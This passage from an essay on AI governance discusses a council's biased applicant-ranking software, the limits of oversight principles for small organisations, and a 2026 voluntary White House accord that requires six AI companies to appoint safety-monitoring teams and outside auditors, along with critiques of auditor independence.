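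But a contained system can still be unfair. The council's training software stayed within its permissions and produced rankings that staff could read, but it still disadvantaged women who had left work to care for children. Some of the principles are also unrealistic for small organizations. A town hall can't force a supplier to reveal a model's reasoning and may not be able to afford continuous testing, but it can limit access, keep its own logs and practise switching the system off. The criticism about profit applies here too, because Microsoft sells access-control and monitoring tools.

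### Outside auditors for six US companies

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

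The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

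This is close to IT governance, with a team to do the work, standards to direct it and a board committee to monitor it. The outside auditor adds the independent check that IBM's ethics board lacks, though how useful it is will depend on the details. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies hire their own auditors, who may fear losing the contract after a harsh report, and the announced deadlines don't require anyone to publish the findings.

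Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but they work under legal standards and can lose their licences. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors, which is a good question, though her firm sells the kind of assurance she discusses. Consultancies are also writing about the accord. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), one of whom is a risk-consulting partner at the professional services firm EY, recommend more active oversight by boards.

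A Spanish organization that buys a model from one of the six companies could ask for the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the main findings. The answers would help it judge the supplier, but not its own use of the model. An auditor who checks whether a model unexpectedly gets into computer systems will not examine how a town council uses it to rank applicants for its courses.
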